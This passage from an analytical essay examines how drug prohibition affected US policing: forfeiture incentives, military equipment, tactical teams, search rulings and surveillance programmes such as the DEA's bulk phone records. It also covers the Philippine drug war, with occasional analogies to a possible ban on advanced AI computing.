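Both studies report associations, and strict states might have more joint investigations with federal agents for reasons unrelated to their forfeiture laws. Missouri's experience makes it more believable that police are avoiding those laws, because police there reportedly turned to equitable sharing after the legislature directed forfeiture proceeds to schools. Years later, the police chief of Columbia, Missouri, described forfeiture money as "pennies from heaven" that could buy "a toy or something that you need".

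### Deficits and arrests

To study police when they need money more than usual, Makowsky and colleagues combined records of 31 million arrests by 4,874 police departments in 36 states, from 2002 to 2012, with data on local government deficits. A deficit can reduce arrests because police have fewer resources, or increase them because police need revenue. If the need for revenue affects arrests, deficits should have a different effect in states that let police keep more than half of what they seize.

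Where police could keep forfeiture proceeds, deficits were associated with relatively more drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people. Arrests for drunk driving, which often bring in fees and fines, followed the same pattern. The rules on keeping proceeds made no significant difference to drug arrests of white people or to drug arrests overall, although prostitution arrests rose for all three groups. Arrests of Black people for violent crime, which brings in little revenue, showed no similar increase once drug arrests were accounted for.

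Makowsky and colleagues' coefficients imply that a budget deficit ten percentage points larger went with about 12 per cent fewer drug arrests of Black people where police could not keep forfeiture proceeds, and with almost no change where they could. The researchers describe an increase in arrests, but the chance to earn money seems instead to have prevented a fall that tighter budgets would have brought.

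The racial difference could arise without the police intending it. Officers can more easily find people who sell drugs on the street than people who sell to friends at home, and poorer defendants are less able to contest a seizure. But the study cannot separate these explanations from prejudice.

This design is better than a plain comparison of states, since a state's permanent characteristics cannot explain why its police respond differently to deficits. Its weakness is that only five of the 36 states stopped police from keeping most of the proceeds, so anything else that made those five respond unusually to deficits would distort the result.

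### Does forfeiture reduce crime?

Police and prosecutors argue that prison alone leaves a drug organisation with its cash, cars and houses, so the next manager can carry on. Forfeiture removes that capital. It can also take property from criminals abroad whom no court can try, and it can compensate victims. The Justice Department used forfeited money, much of it from civil cases, to repay more than $4 billion to victims of the financier Bernard Madoff.

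The best evidence for deterrence comes from the 1984 law. Police in Florida, Georgia and Texas stood to gain little from it because their states already let them keep everything, but police in California and New York stood to gain a great deal. Kantor and colleagues compared crime in 591 counties in 38 states between 1977 and 1992. Reported crime fell by about 17 per cent in counties where the federal terms were better than the state's, relative to the other counties. Nearly all of the fall was in burglary and theft. Giving larger counties more weight reduced the estimate to 10 per cent.

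The researchers tested their result in several ways. Crime had followed similar trends in both groups of states just before 1984. When they assigned imaginary forfeiture rules to Canadian provinces, they found no effect. House prices rose where reported crime fell, which suggests that people had not merely stopped reporting crimes.

The size of the effect is still open to doubt. The 1984 Act also changed federal sentencing and bail, and if states responded differently to those changes, the estimate for forfeiture would include the resulting differences in crime. The forfeiture rules varied by state, but the uncertainty calculation treats counties within a state as independent, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Forfeiture money was also a small part of most police budgets, so a 17 per cent fall in all reported crime seems too large.

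The same study found that drug arrests rose by about 37 per cent in the affected cities, though only from 1988, while other arrests did not change. The researchers attribute the delay to the time it took to set up drug squads. Road deaths rose by roughly 18 to 23 per cent, perhaps because officers had moved away from traffic patrols. The number of officers did not increase, so if these results are right, the money shifted existing officers towards drug work.

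The Institute for Justice's *Does Forfeiture Work* (2021) used data from Arizona, Hawaii, Iowa, Michigan and Minnesota to test whether forfeiture helps police fight crime. It reported no evidence that higher proceeds led police to solve more crimes or reduced drug use, and some evidence that police forfeited more when local unemployment rose. The institute wants to abolish civil forfeiture, so independent confirmation would be valuable, but academic researchers have reached similar findings on revenue.

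New Mexico provided a test in the opposite direction when it abolished civil forfeiture in 2015. It required a criminal conviction, sent all proceeds to the state's general fund and barred police from transferring seizures worth less than $50,000 to federal agencies. The Institute for Justice compared the state with Colorado and Texas and found no sign that the reform had increased crime. Three states are too few to detect a small effect, but an increase as large as 17 per cent should have been visible. The reform also took hold slowly, as Albuquerque kept seizing cars under a city ordinance until 2018, when a federal judge ruled that the programme gave officials an unconstitutional incentive to pursue forfeitures for profit.

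Federal records also count against the claim that forfeiture mainly disrupts criminal organisations. In 2017 the Justice Department's inspector general examined 100 cash seizures by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), most of them at airports, stations and similar places. The agency could show that 44 had advanced or been related to a criminal investigation. It could not show this for the other 56, though some of that money may well have come from drugs.

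### The law since 2015

Attorney General Eric Holder stopped most federal adoptions of local seizures in 2015, and Jeff Sessions restored them in 2017. Four states have abolished civil forfeiture: Maine, Nebraska, New Mexico and North Carolina.

The Supreme Court limited state forfeitures in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), holding unanimously that the constitutional ban on excessive fines applies to the states. Indiana had tried to take a Land Rover from a man who had sold small amounts of heroin. He had bought it for $42,000 with life-insurance money, and the maximum fine for his crime was $10,000. Indiana's courts eventually let him keep the car.

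*Culley v. Marshall* (2024) concerned two women whose cars Alabama police seized after finding drugs on other people who were driving them. Both women got their cars back as innocent owners, but only after more than a year. They argued that owners should have an early hearing on whether the police may keep the property until the case is decided. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3, holding that the Constitution requires only a timely forfeiture hearing. Two justices in the majority, Neil Gorsuch and Clarence Thomas, nevertheless questioned whether modern civil forfeiture is constitutional.

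In November 2024 the Justice Department suspended most DEA searches of travellers who had supposedly consented, but still allowed those that were part of an existing investigation. The inspector general had found that the DEA was paying an airline employee for tips about passengers who booked at short notice. The employee received a share of the cash agents seized, which came to tens of thousands of dollars over several years. This is direct evidence that a financial incentive influenced whom agents stopped, although the incentive was an informant's.

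The FAIR Act bill would end equitable sharing, send federal proceeds to the Treasury and require clear and convincing evidence for forfeiture. The House Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in 2023. Despite support from both parties, neither chamber passed it before that Congress ended, and law enforcement still keeps the money.

Forfeiture still involves large sums. The Institute for Justice counted more than $3 billion in forfeitures by the federal government, 42 states and the District of Columbia in 2018. In October 2025 federal prosecutors filed a civil forfeiture suit for about $15 billion in bitcoin, which they linked to a fraud operation in Cambodia. Because one fraud case can involve more money than several years of ordinary forfeitures, annual totals are a poor guide to how often police take money from motorists.

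### Military equipment

In the defence act for 1990 and 1991, Congress allowed the Pentagon to give surplus equipment to federal and state agencies for drug enforcement. In 1996 it opened the programme to any law-enforcement purpose, though requests concerning drugs or terrorism still have priority. The programme, now known as 1033 after a section of the 1996 act, has given out equipment that originally cost more than $7 billion. Much of it is ordinary equipment such as clothing, tools and office furniture, but it also includes rifles and armoured vehicles.

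Police pay little more than shipping and upkeep for military equipment, and they have generally had to use it within a year. A department that accepts an armoured vehicle therefore has some reason to find uses for it.

This power has also expanded and contracted. After police confronted protesters in Ferguson, Missouri, with armoured vehicles in 2014, President Obama banned some transfers and recalled equipment such as grenade launchers, bayonets and tracked vehicles. President Trump lifted the restrictions in 2017, and President Biden imposed new ones in 2022. Trump revoked those in 2025 and ordered officials to supply police with more equipment.

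When Sessions announced the 2017 change, he said that studies had shown the equipment reduced crime. Two such studies had appeared that year in the same economics journal. Police in high-crime areas may ask for more equipment, which would make it look as if equipment caused crime, so both teams used variation in supply unrelated to local crime. Vincenzo Bove and Evelina Gavrilova used changes in national military spending, which affect how much surplus is available. They estimated that a 10 per cent increase in equipment reduced crime by 5.9 offences per 100,000 people, a small reduction from a national rate of more than 3,000. Matthew Harris and colleagues used factors such as distance to the surplus depots. They found fewer assaults on officers, fewer complaints from the public and more arrests for drug crimes.

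Two articles in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2021 undermined these findings. Anna Gunderson and colleagues showed that the federal records used in the earlier work were unreliable, and that county totals did not show which departments had the equipment. When they repeated the analysis with better data, they found no credible evidence that the equipment reduced crime.

Kenneth Lowande examined 3.8 million archived inventory records and found that most of the variation in the equipment police held came from sources the earlier studies had not observed. He then used Obama's recall as a natural experiment, comparing departments that had to return equipment with departments that kept similar items, and found that the recall hardly changed violent crime or officer safety.

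Lowande's test avoids the problem of police choosing their own equipment, because the federal government ordered the recall. But the recall covered only a few types of equipment, and returning items such as bayonets was unlikely to raise crime. The test is good evidence that this recall did no noticeable harm, and weaker evidence about rifles and wheeled armoured vehicles, which most departments kept.

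Harris and colleagues found an increase in drug arrests, the only one of these results that bears directly on whether free equipment changed police priorities. The increase is consistent with the equipment drawing police towards drug work, but the finding depends on the kind of federal records that Gunderson and colleagues found unreliable. The other results concern the benefits of a power that drug enforcement helped to create.

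### Tactical teams

American police formed the first special weapons and tactics (SWAT) teams in the 1960s for emergencies such as sniper attacks and hostage-taking. Peter Kraska, a criminologist who surveyed police departments, estimated that these teams went out about 3,000 times a year in the early 1980s and tens of thousands of times a year by the late 1990s. Most of the growth came from serving search warrants, chiefly for drugs.

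Jonathan Mummolo's *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime but may harm police reputation* (2018) examined what police tactical teams achieve. He had unusually good data from Maryland, where the state had required police to report every deployment. It introduced the requirement after a 2008 raid in which a tactical team entered a small-town mayor's home over a parcel of cannabis that had nothing to do with him, and shot his two dogs. About nine in ten deployments between 2010 and 2014 were to serve search warrants. Teams went more often to areas with more Black residents, even after Mummolo allowed for local crime rates. The reporting law expired in 2014, but the teams continued to operate.

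Mummolo also followed thousands of police agencies nationwide from 2000 to 2008, comparing crime and officer safety before and after an agency acquired a tactical team. He found no detectable improvement in either. In survey experiments, people shown a picture of heavily armed officers were less willing to support an increase in police funding than people shown officers in ordinary uniform.

The national comparison measures only the average effect of having a team, so teams may still save lives in the sieges for which police created them. But those sieges account for few deployments and cannot justify most of what the teams do.

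### Which results show cause

The strongest evidence that money changed police behaviour comes from the rise in drug arrests after 1984 and the different responses to deficits in the 2000s. In both cases researchers could compare how police in different states reacted to a change, instead of comparing states that had always been different. Neither result is conclusive, because the 1984 Act did several things at once and the deficit study had few states to compare. The county budget cuts were probably also a response to seizures, but they show what county politicians did with the money.

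Seizures and drug arrests are higher in generous states, and federal payments to police are larger in strict ones, but these associations don't establish cause. They agree with the stronger studies, which makes coincidence less likely. The studies of military equipment and tactical teams mainly tested their effects rather than police incentives. One of them found an increase in drug arrests, but that finding is based on doubtful records.

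This evidence supports a narrower claim than the critics' second premise. Money appears to have influenced which crimes police pursued and which legal route they used. Apart from the history of lobbying, there is little evidence that money led legislatures to grant the powers, and there were surges of drug enforcement long before 1984.

The incentive to seize property could be much stronger under a ban on advanced computing, because a server with eight high-end AI chips can cost several hundred thousand dollars, hundreds of times the median forfeiture. A legislature could remove most of that incentive by requiring a conviction and sending the proceeds to the general budget, as New Mexico did. It would also have to prevent enforcers from keeping the chips for their own use.

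## Court rulings and surveillance records

American court rulings and surveillance records give some support to the critics' third premise, that powers adopted to fight drugs persist and spread to other uses. Several powers did spread far beyond drugs. But others were first used against bootleggers or tax evaders and only later in drug cases, and the Supreme Court has also used drug cases to limit police powers.

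### Crimes without a complainant

A burglary victim usually calls the police, lists what is missing and may testify. In a drug sale, the buyer and seller agree to the deal and want to hide it, so neither reports it. Police have to look for such crimes by paying informants, posing as buyers, stopping cars, searching homes or listening to calls. Drugs are also easy to flush away, which gives officers a reason to search without warning.

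Other consensual crimes, such as illegal betting and bootlegging, create the same difficulty. The rule that police may search a car without a warrant dates from *Carroll v. United States* (1925), in which federal agents found liquor behind the upholstery of a bootlegger's car. A ban on large training runs would face the same problem, because a developer and the firm renting chips to it would both want to keep the deal secret.

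The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant, which a judge issues if there is probable cause. Since *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), state courts as well as federal ones have had to exclude most evidence from illegal searches. A drug prosecution usually fails without the drugs, whereas a robbery prosecution can often survive the loss of some evidence because the victim can testify. Drug defendants therefore have a strong reason to challenge searches, and their cases supply many of the appeals in which judges make search law.

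### Rulings that widened police powers

Until 1983, police who wanted a warrant based on an informant's tip had to show how the informant knew about the crime and why anyone should believe him. A later ruling on Open Casebook recounts that the Supreme Court set that test in *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), after officers swore only that a "credible person" had told them about narcotics in a house. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), an anonymous letter accused a suburban couple of bringing drugs from Florida. The letter failed the test, but police had confirmed some of the travel it predicted. The Court dropped the test and told judges to weigh all the circumstances.

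In *Navarette v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that an anonymous call about a dangerous driver was enough to justify a stop. The officers had found marijuana in the truck they pulled over. In *One Cheer for Stephen Breyer*, Root sides with Justice Antonin Scalia, whose dissent called the majority's reasoning a "freedom-destroying cocktail".

Police need no suspicion to use a drug-sniffing dog on luggage in a public place. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Court reasoned that a sniff is not a search, because it reveals only whether the bag contains contraband. In 2005 it applied the same reasoning to lawfully stopped cars. An alert then gives police grounds to open the bag or car, so the dog's accuracy matters. Suppose that one car in 100 contains drugs, and that a dog alerts to 90 per cent of those cars and 5 per cent of the others. Only about 15 per cent of its alerts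 would be correct.

The Court loosened the rules on searching drivers even more. Under *United States v. Robinson* (1973), police who arrest someone for a driving offence may search everything in the person's pockets. The officer in that case had found heroin in a crumpled cigarette packet. In *California v. Charles Steven Acevedo* (1991), a federal agent in Hawaii had intercepted a parcel of marijuana. Police in California let a man collect it, then saw a visitor leave his flat with a paper bag of about the right size and put it in a car. They stopped the car and opened the bag without a warrant. Earlier decisions had required a warrant to open a closed bag, even inside a car, but the Court overturned them by six votes to three (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

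*Whren v. United States* (1996) held that police may stop a driver for a traffic violation even if their real aim is to look for drugs. Most drivers break some traffic rule sooner or later, so officers can stop almost anyone they follow for long enough. *Constitutional Failure*, a book review in the Michigan Law Review, argues that the Court empowered police in the war on drugs in large part through such procedural rulings.

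Drug testing went further, because the government could test people without individual suspicion. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court upheld blood and urine tests for railway workers involved in accidents. According to the encyclopedia entry *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives Association 489 U.S. 602 (1989)*, the Court had never before approved a bodily search without an arrest or individual suspicion, except in prison. It relied on an exception for "special needs" unrelated to criminal law enforcement, which evolved gradually, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Governmental Drug Testing Programs*.

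On the same day, the Court approved drug tests for customs officers seeking jobs that involved guns or drug interdiction. Scalia, who had supported the railway tests, called the customs tests an "immolation of privacy and human dignity in symbolic opposition to drug use", according to Reason's *Scalia's Mixed Drug War Record*. By 2002, schools could test every pupil who joined a competitive activity, including the choir.

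### The "drug exception" claim

Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in his dissent from the railway ruling that "there is no drug exception to the Constitution" and objected that the majority had just made one. Only Justice William Brennan joined him (Education Week, 1989). The ACLU, a civil liberties group, credits Marshall with coining the term "drug exception," but the subtitle of Wisotsky's *Crackdown* (1987) had already referred to an "emerging drug exception to the Bill of Rights."

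Many legal scholars accept some version of the claim that the drug war weakened protections against police searches. Vitiello, in *The End of the War on Drugs, the Peace Dividend*, argues that it "profoundly eroded" the Fourth Amendment. *From Your Lips…* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2014) reports that Walter Dellinger, a former acting solicitor general, believed the wish to suppress drugs largely drove the search rulings of the 1970s.

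Taken literally, the phrase is misleading, because most of these rulings apply to every crime. Police may now search a bag in a car for stolen jewellery on the same terms as for marijuana. This supports the critics' third premise, because when a court loosens the rules in a drug case, the new power extends to other crimes at once, without a vote by any legislature.

The Court has also refused some powers for drug enforcement that it allowed for other purposes. In 1990 it approved roadblocks to catch drunk drivers, but in 2000 it ruled against roadblocks to find drugs because their main aim was ordinary crime control. In 1997 it struck down a Georgia law that required candidates for state office to take drug tests. In 2001 it ruled against a public hospital that had tested pregnant women for drugs and passed the results to police.

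The way the justices choose their cases also distorts the record. Legal experts told the Los Angeles Times in the 1980s (*Rulings in Last Four Years Give Police More Authority*) that the Court usually agreed to hear a criminal case only when a lower court had ruled for the suspect. A court that mostly reviews decisions against the police will produce many rulings in their favour, even if it treats drug cases like any others.

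### Drug cases that strengthened privacy

Drug cases also produced some of the most important limits on modern surveillance. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal imager at a house in Oregon and detected heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Court held 5–4 that using a device not in general public use to learn about the inside of a home is a search, which normally requires a warrant.

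*United States v. Jones* (2012) concerned a suspected cocaine dealer whose car police had tracked with GPS for 28 days without a valid warrant. All nine justices ruled against the government. Five of them also indicated that long-term tracking can violate privacy even if police never touch the car. *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) established that police need a warrant to bring a drug dog to the front door of a house.

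In 2014 the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Wurie* together with *Riley v. California*. Boston police had arrested Brima Wurie after an apparent drug sale, then used the call log on his phone to find his flat, where they discovered crack and a gun. The justices unanimously ruled that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Dellinger wrote soon afterwards that the Court might no longer be the chief supporter of the war on drugs.

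These protections also apply to investigations of all other crimes. The Court relied partly on Jones and Riley in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a robbery case, when it required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records. Drug enforcement forced the Court to decide what police could do with each new technology, and the Court often ruled against the police. People now have strong protection against searches of their homes and phones, but much less against searches of their cars and luggage.

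### Wiretaps

Official statistics give some idea of how often police use the surveillance powers that courts allow. Under a 1968 law, federal and state officials must report the wiretaps that judges authorise. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 authorisations that year. Drugs were the most serious offence under investigation in 887 of them, or 51 per cent. The average wiretap ran for 47 days and cost $92,963. One in a Massachusetts drug case captured 315,815 messages in 98 days, many presumably from people who were not suspects.

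Ten years earlier there were 4,148 wiretaps, of which 3,292, or 79 per cent, were for drug cases. Wiretaps for other crimes fell only from 856 to 848, so nearly all of the decline seems to have come from drug cases.

But the statistics record only the most serious offence in each application, and prosecutors may have changed how they fill in the form. Drug Policy Facts' *Total Number of Wiretaps for Drug Offenses in the US* gives the drug share for 2019 as 39 per cent. Adding a category that includes other drug-related offences raises that to 76 per cent. For 2025, the two categories together make up 83 per cent, or about 1,440 wiretaps. Even if all of those involved drugs, the number of reported drug wiretaps fell by at least 56 per cent in ten years.

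Gaps in reporting might explain some of the decline. The Administrative Office leaves out reports that fail its quality checks, and a Federal Judicial Center study cited by JD Supra found that county prosecutors might interpret the form differently. Annual changes are especially unreliable. For example, the DEA reported 1,157 wiretaps in 2024 and 416 in 2025, mainly because it had cleared a backlog in 2024.

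A real fall in wiretaps would not prove that police were watching fewer people, because wiretap figures do not include phone seizures or requests for location records. Encryption gives police a reason to use those methods instead. Officials encountered it in 525 wiretaps in 2025 and could not read the messages in 486 of them.

### Delayed-notice warrants

Police who search a home normally have to tell the owner. A delayed-notice or "sneak and peek" warrant lets them search it secretly, take photographs and tell the owner weeks later. Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, authorised these warrants for any federal crime. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the Justice Department had urged Congress to pass it so that agents could investigate terrorists without tipping them off.

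Drug agents had used delayed-notice search warrants long before the USA PATRIOT Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021) describes two earlier cases in which agents secretly entered suspected methamphetamine laboratories. Appeals courts disagreed about whether the Constitution required prompt notice, but neither excluded the evidence. Section 213 of the act removed most of the doubt about whether such warrants were legal.

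The warrants then became routine. EFF reports 47 searches between September 2001 and April 2003. Total requests grew from 3,970 in fiscal 2010 to 11,129 in fiscal 2013. Of the 2013 requests, 9,401 concerned drugs and 51 concerned terrorism. In fiscal 2023 courts received 16,987 requests for new warrants and 9,328 for extensions, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*. Drugs were the subject of 72 per cent of the warrants. Judges refused only 73 of the new warrants, which might mean that they rarely scrutinise the requests or that agents rarely submit weak ones.

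Congress acted after a terrorist attack, and drug agents became the main users of these warrants. This looks like strong evidence that emergency powers spread, but it doesn't show a drug power spreading to other crimes. Requests for the warrants also fell, from 19,666 in fiscal 2021 to 16,987 in fiscal 2023.

Some of the earlier growth may even reflect stronger privacy protection. After Jones, agents needed a warrant to attach a tracking device to a car, and the warrant would be useless for tracking if they had to disclose it immediately. These totals therefore probably include some searches that agents used to carry out without a warrant.

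### Bulk phone records and Hemisphere

The law lets the DEA issue administrative subpoenas, without asking a judge, for business records that are "relevant or material" to a drug investigation. From 1992 to 2013 it used them to collect records of all calls that customers of several phone companies made from the United States to countries it linked to drugs. The records contained the numbers, dates and lengths of the calls but not what people said. Agents with a suspect's number could search the collection for his contacts.

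Almost everyone whose records are in a bulk collection was not a target of the investigation. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019) found that neither the DEA nor the Justice Department had carried out a comprehensive legal analysis before bulk collection began. It also found that other federal agencies had used the records an unknown number of times in investigations with no apparent connection to drugs. emptywheel's *DEA Likely Has More Than One Dragnet* (2015) describes one such investigation, into breaches of sanctions on Iran.

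From 2008 the DEA also collected the names of everyone who bought a particular product, reportedly money-counting machines, from selected sellers. It checked the names against police databases to find new suspects, so it searched for buyers before it suspected them of anything. It set no rules for how long to keep the names.

Agents had instructions to conceal where their leads came from through "parallel construction", which means obtaining the same facts again by an ordinary route. An agent who found a number in the collection might send the phone company a new subpoena for that number and show only the result in court, leaving a defendant who didn't know about the original search unable to challenge it. The Office of the Inspector General saw nothing inherently wrong with parallel construction, comparing it to checking a confidential tip. But some training materials said that agents could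 not share the original results with prosecutors, who have a duty to look for evidence that might help the defence.

The Justice Department, not a court, suspended the collection in the summer of 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The NSA's programme began after the 2001 attacks, about nine years after the DEA's, and USA Today reported in 2015 that it was modelled on the DEA's. This is good evidence for the critics, because a drug programme ran in secret for two decades, served other purposes and apparently inspired a larger one, and the government stopped it only after an unrelated leak.

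The DEA replaced its bulk collection of phone records with subpoenas for particular numbers, leaving the phone companies to hold and search the rest. But the DEA often accepted a single sentence as justification for a request, and its audits didn't check whether the request concerned drugs. The Inspector General also faced long delays in getting documents from the agency.

A similar service, Hemisphere, began in 2007 under a federal programme against drug trafficking. A phone company, which the press has identified as AT&T, keeps billions of call records and analyses them when police send a subpoena. The Office of the Inspector General released a less redacted version of its report in March 2025. The Cato Institute, which had sought the release, quotes the report's finding that the DEA did not complete a thorough legal assessment until January 2013, and that this assessment remained a draft.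 A DEA analyst claimed that the service identified relevant numbers with about 80 per cent accuracy, but the investigators could not confirm this.

The DEA argued that Hemisphere did not belong in the Inspector General's 2019 report because the company, not the government, held the data. The investigators replied that the legal and privacy issues "do not disappear" when a company does the work. Hemisphere was still active at the time of the report. In 2023 Senator Ron Wyden revealed that police could also use it in cases unrelated to drugs. In 2025 the Cato Institute knew of no public evidence that the program had ended.

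### From drug money to general financial monitoring

Banks watch their customers partly because governments wanted to find drug money. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 led to a rule that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, but its sponsors were at least as worried about tax evasion and organised crime as about drugs. Congress made money laundering a federal crime in the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986.

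Drugs played a larger part in the spread of these rules to other countries. The 1988 UN convention required countries to punish the laundering of drug money. A year later, the G7 group of rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force to set standards for banks. The task force's first recommendations, in 1990, concentrated on drug proceeds. It extended them to other serious crimes in 1996, to terrorist financing in 2001 and to the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012.

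Since 1996, American banks have also had to report suspicious transactions on a standard form, without telling the customer. In fiscal 2023 the Treasury received about 4.6 million of these reports and nearly 21 million reports of large cash transactions, and presumably few of the customers were drug traffickers.

Inflation widened this monitoring without any new law. The $10,000 threshold stayed the same for more than half a century while prices rose more than sevenfold, so the duty came to cover transactions that were much smaller in real terms. A fixed compute threshold could similarly come to cover ordinary hardware as it improved.

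Governments can also scale back financial monitoring. A 2021 law required most small companies in the United States to tell the Treasury who owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country. Still, the international rules are the clearest case of a system that governments built to fight drugs and then used for many other purposes.

### What the records leave out

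Courts rarely hear from people whom police searched without finding anything. They face no charge, so they have no evidence to exclude, and a lawsuit would usually cost more than they could win. Many other searches happen because a driver consented, and some police forces keep no record of these searches.

The wiretap report counts court orders rather than people, and it omits national security wiretaps. The figures for delayed-notice warrants cover only federal courts. Neither includes the administrative subpoenas behind the DEA's phone collection, which no judge saw. Verizon's *United States Transparency Report* lists subpoenas, court orders, warrants and emergency requests separately, which suggests how many kinds of surveillance the wiretap report leaves out. The official statistics are therefore a poor measure of surveillance as a whole, though they work better for particular methods.

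### How much is due to drug prohibition?

The table compares the original targets of five powers with their later uses.

| Power | Original target | Later uses |
|---|---|---|
| Car searches without a warrant | alcohol smugglers | drugs and all other crimes |
| Wiretaps under the 1968 law | organised crime, especially illegal gambling | mostly drugs |
| Delayed-notice warrants | drug laboratories, among others | terrorism in principle, mostly drugs in practice |
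| Bulk phone records | drug traffickers | sanctions and other federal cases |
| Cash reports by banks | tax evasion and organised crime | drugs, terrorism and other crimes |

Only the collection of phone records clearly began with drug prohibition, though delayed-notice warrants arguably did too. More often, police used an existing power heavily against drugs. Alcohol and gambling also appear in the table because their buyers, like drug buyers, don't complain to the police. Any ban on a consensual trade may therefore create pressure for surveillance.

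Federal warrants suggest how strong that pressure is. Drug offenders made up 30.0 per cent of people sentenced in federal courts in fiscal 2024, according to *Sentencing Commission Releases Preliminary FY24 Fourth Quarterly Data Report* (2024), but drug cases accounted for 72 per cent of delayed-notice warrants the previous year. Drug cases thus produced about six times as many of these warrants per person sentenced as other cases did. Almost another 30 per cent of those sentenced were immigration offenders, whose cases seldom need secret searches. Without them, the ratio is still about three and a half.

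Cannabis legalisation offers a more direct test of whether prohibition leads to more searches. Researchers at Stanford University compared traffic stops in Colorado and Washington, which legalised the drug in 2012, with stops in twelve states that did not. Searches fell substantially in the two states that legalised, with no similar fall in the others. Cannabis prohibition had therefore caused many of the searches at traffic stops in those two states.

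Much of the rest had other causes. Fear of terrorism led Congress to pass section 213 in 2001 and banks to start looking for terrorist funds. Violent crime rose sharply in the 1960s, before most of the drug rulings, and contributed to the 1968 wiretap law. That year the Supreme Court also allowed police to stop and frisk people on reasonable suspicion, in a case about a suspected plan to rob a shop.

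Cheaper technology made it practical to collect billions of phone records. The legal basis for collecting them without a warrant also came from outside drug enforcement. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the case of a man accused of making untaxed whiskey, the Supreme Court held that bank customers have no constitutional right to privacy in records the bank holds. Three years later, in a robbery case, the Court applied the same principle to the numbers people dial.

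## Comparisons between regimes under the same treaties

Most of the evidence on courts and police budgets comes from the United States, so it cannot be used to separate the effects of banning drugs from the effects of American politics. Other governments apply the same three treaties very differently. Philippine police killed thousands of drug suspects, while Portugal stopped prosecuting people for carrying small amounts. Policy also varies widely within the United States. Within a few years, the armed forces began blowing up boats they suspected of smuggling cocaine, and Oregon decriminalised possession and then made it a crime again. Throughout, pharmacies legally sold drugs that street dealers could be imprisoned for selling.

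### The Philippine campaign

Rodrigo Duterte won the Philippine presidency in 2016 after vowing to kill drug dealers, and the police began their campaign as soon as he took office. Local officials listed people they suspected of using or selling drugs. Officers visited their homes and urged them to surrender, and more than a million people did. Police also shot thousands of suspects during raids and undercover drug purchases, usually claiming that the suspect had fought back. Unidentified gunmen killed many more.

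Philippine law-enforcement agencies acknowledge 6,252 deaths, according to Hindustan Times' *Former Philippine leader Rodrigo Duterte pleads not guilty*, while human rights groups put the total as high as 30,000. The official count covers only people who died in declared anti-drug operations up to May 2022, about three a day. It leaves out shootings by unidentified gunmen, many of whom human rights groups believe were police officers or worked for them. The authorities investigated few of these deaths, so the true number may never be known.

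Leakage is a poor explanation for the campaign. In 2015 the government's own Dangerous Drugs Board estimated that the Philippines had 1.8 million drug users, a smaller share of the population than the world average. Duterte spoke of as many as four million, and in 2017 he dismissed the board's chairman for citing the lower figure. Still, in a December 2016 survey by Social Weather Stations, a Philippine polling institute, 85 per cent of respondents were satisfied with the campaign, though 78 per cent worried that they or someone they knew would become a victim of it.

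The killings did not depend on any new drug law. A 2002 statute already punished the sale of any amount of a dangerous drug with life imprisonment. Duterte asked Congress to bring back the death penalty, which the country had abolished in 2006, but the Senate never passed the bill. The International Narcotics Control Board declared in August 2016 that the drug treaties could not justify extrajudicial action against suspects, but it had no way to stop the police, and they continued the killings.

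Public anger interrupted the campaign twice. Duterte took the police off drug operations in January 2017, after officers had murdered a South Korean businessman at their national headquarters, and again that October, after the deaths of several teenagers. Each time he brought them back within months. Officers claimed that one of the teenagers, 17-year-old Kian delos Santos, had shot at them, but security cameras had filmed them dragging him away. In 2018 a court convicted three officers of his murder. Very few other cases ended in a conviction.

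The International Criminal Court (ICC) began a preliminary examination in February 2018, and Duterte announced a month later that the Philippines would leave the court. The withdrawal took effect in 2019, but the ICC kept jurisdiction over crimes committed before then. In March 2025 Philippine authorities arrested Duterte on an ICC warrant and sent him to The Hague. By then he had fallen out with his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., and a friendlier government might have protected him.

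The trial opened on 30 November 2026, and Duterte pleaded not guilty to three counts of crimes against humanity. One count concerns a death squad he allegedly ran as mayor of Davao City, another concerns targeted killings in 2016 and 2017, and the third concerns police "clearance operations" between 2016 and 2018 (HeadTopics, *Duterte Pleads Not Guilty at ICC Trial Over Deadly Anti-Drug Crackdown*). Prosecutors have chosen 84 alleged murders as examples (The Korea Times, *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial*, 2026).

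Murder is a crime against humanity only if it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and the court's statute also requires a state or organisational policy behind the attack. Duterte's lawyers deny that there was such a policy. The judges are unlikely to reach a verdict before 2028, twelve years after the campaign began.

Marcos promised to put more emphasis on treatment, but he has not fully ended the killings. Researchers at the University of the Philippines counted more than 300 drug-related killings in his first year.

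### From boarding parties to air strikes

American interdiction at sea began as police work. The Coast Guard, an armed service with powers of arrest, had fought smugglers since 1973 with limited success, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Navy Narcs* (1984). The Navy mostly stayed out of it. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, passed after the army was used heavily for police work during and after the Civil War, bars soldiers from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. The act did not mention the Navy until Congress amended it in 2021, but the Navy had adopted the same rule by the 1970s.

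In 1981 Congress loosened the separation between the military and civilian law enforcement. According to *Posse Comitatus Revisited*, it did so because the drug problem was growing and federal and local officials could not cope with a "massive drug inflow". This is one of the clearest examples supporting the critics' second premise.

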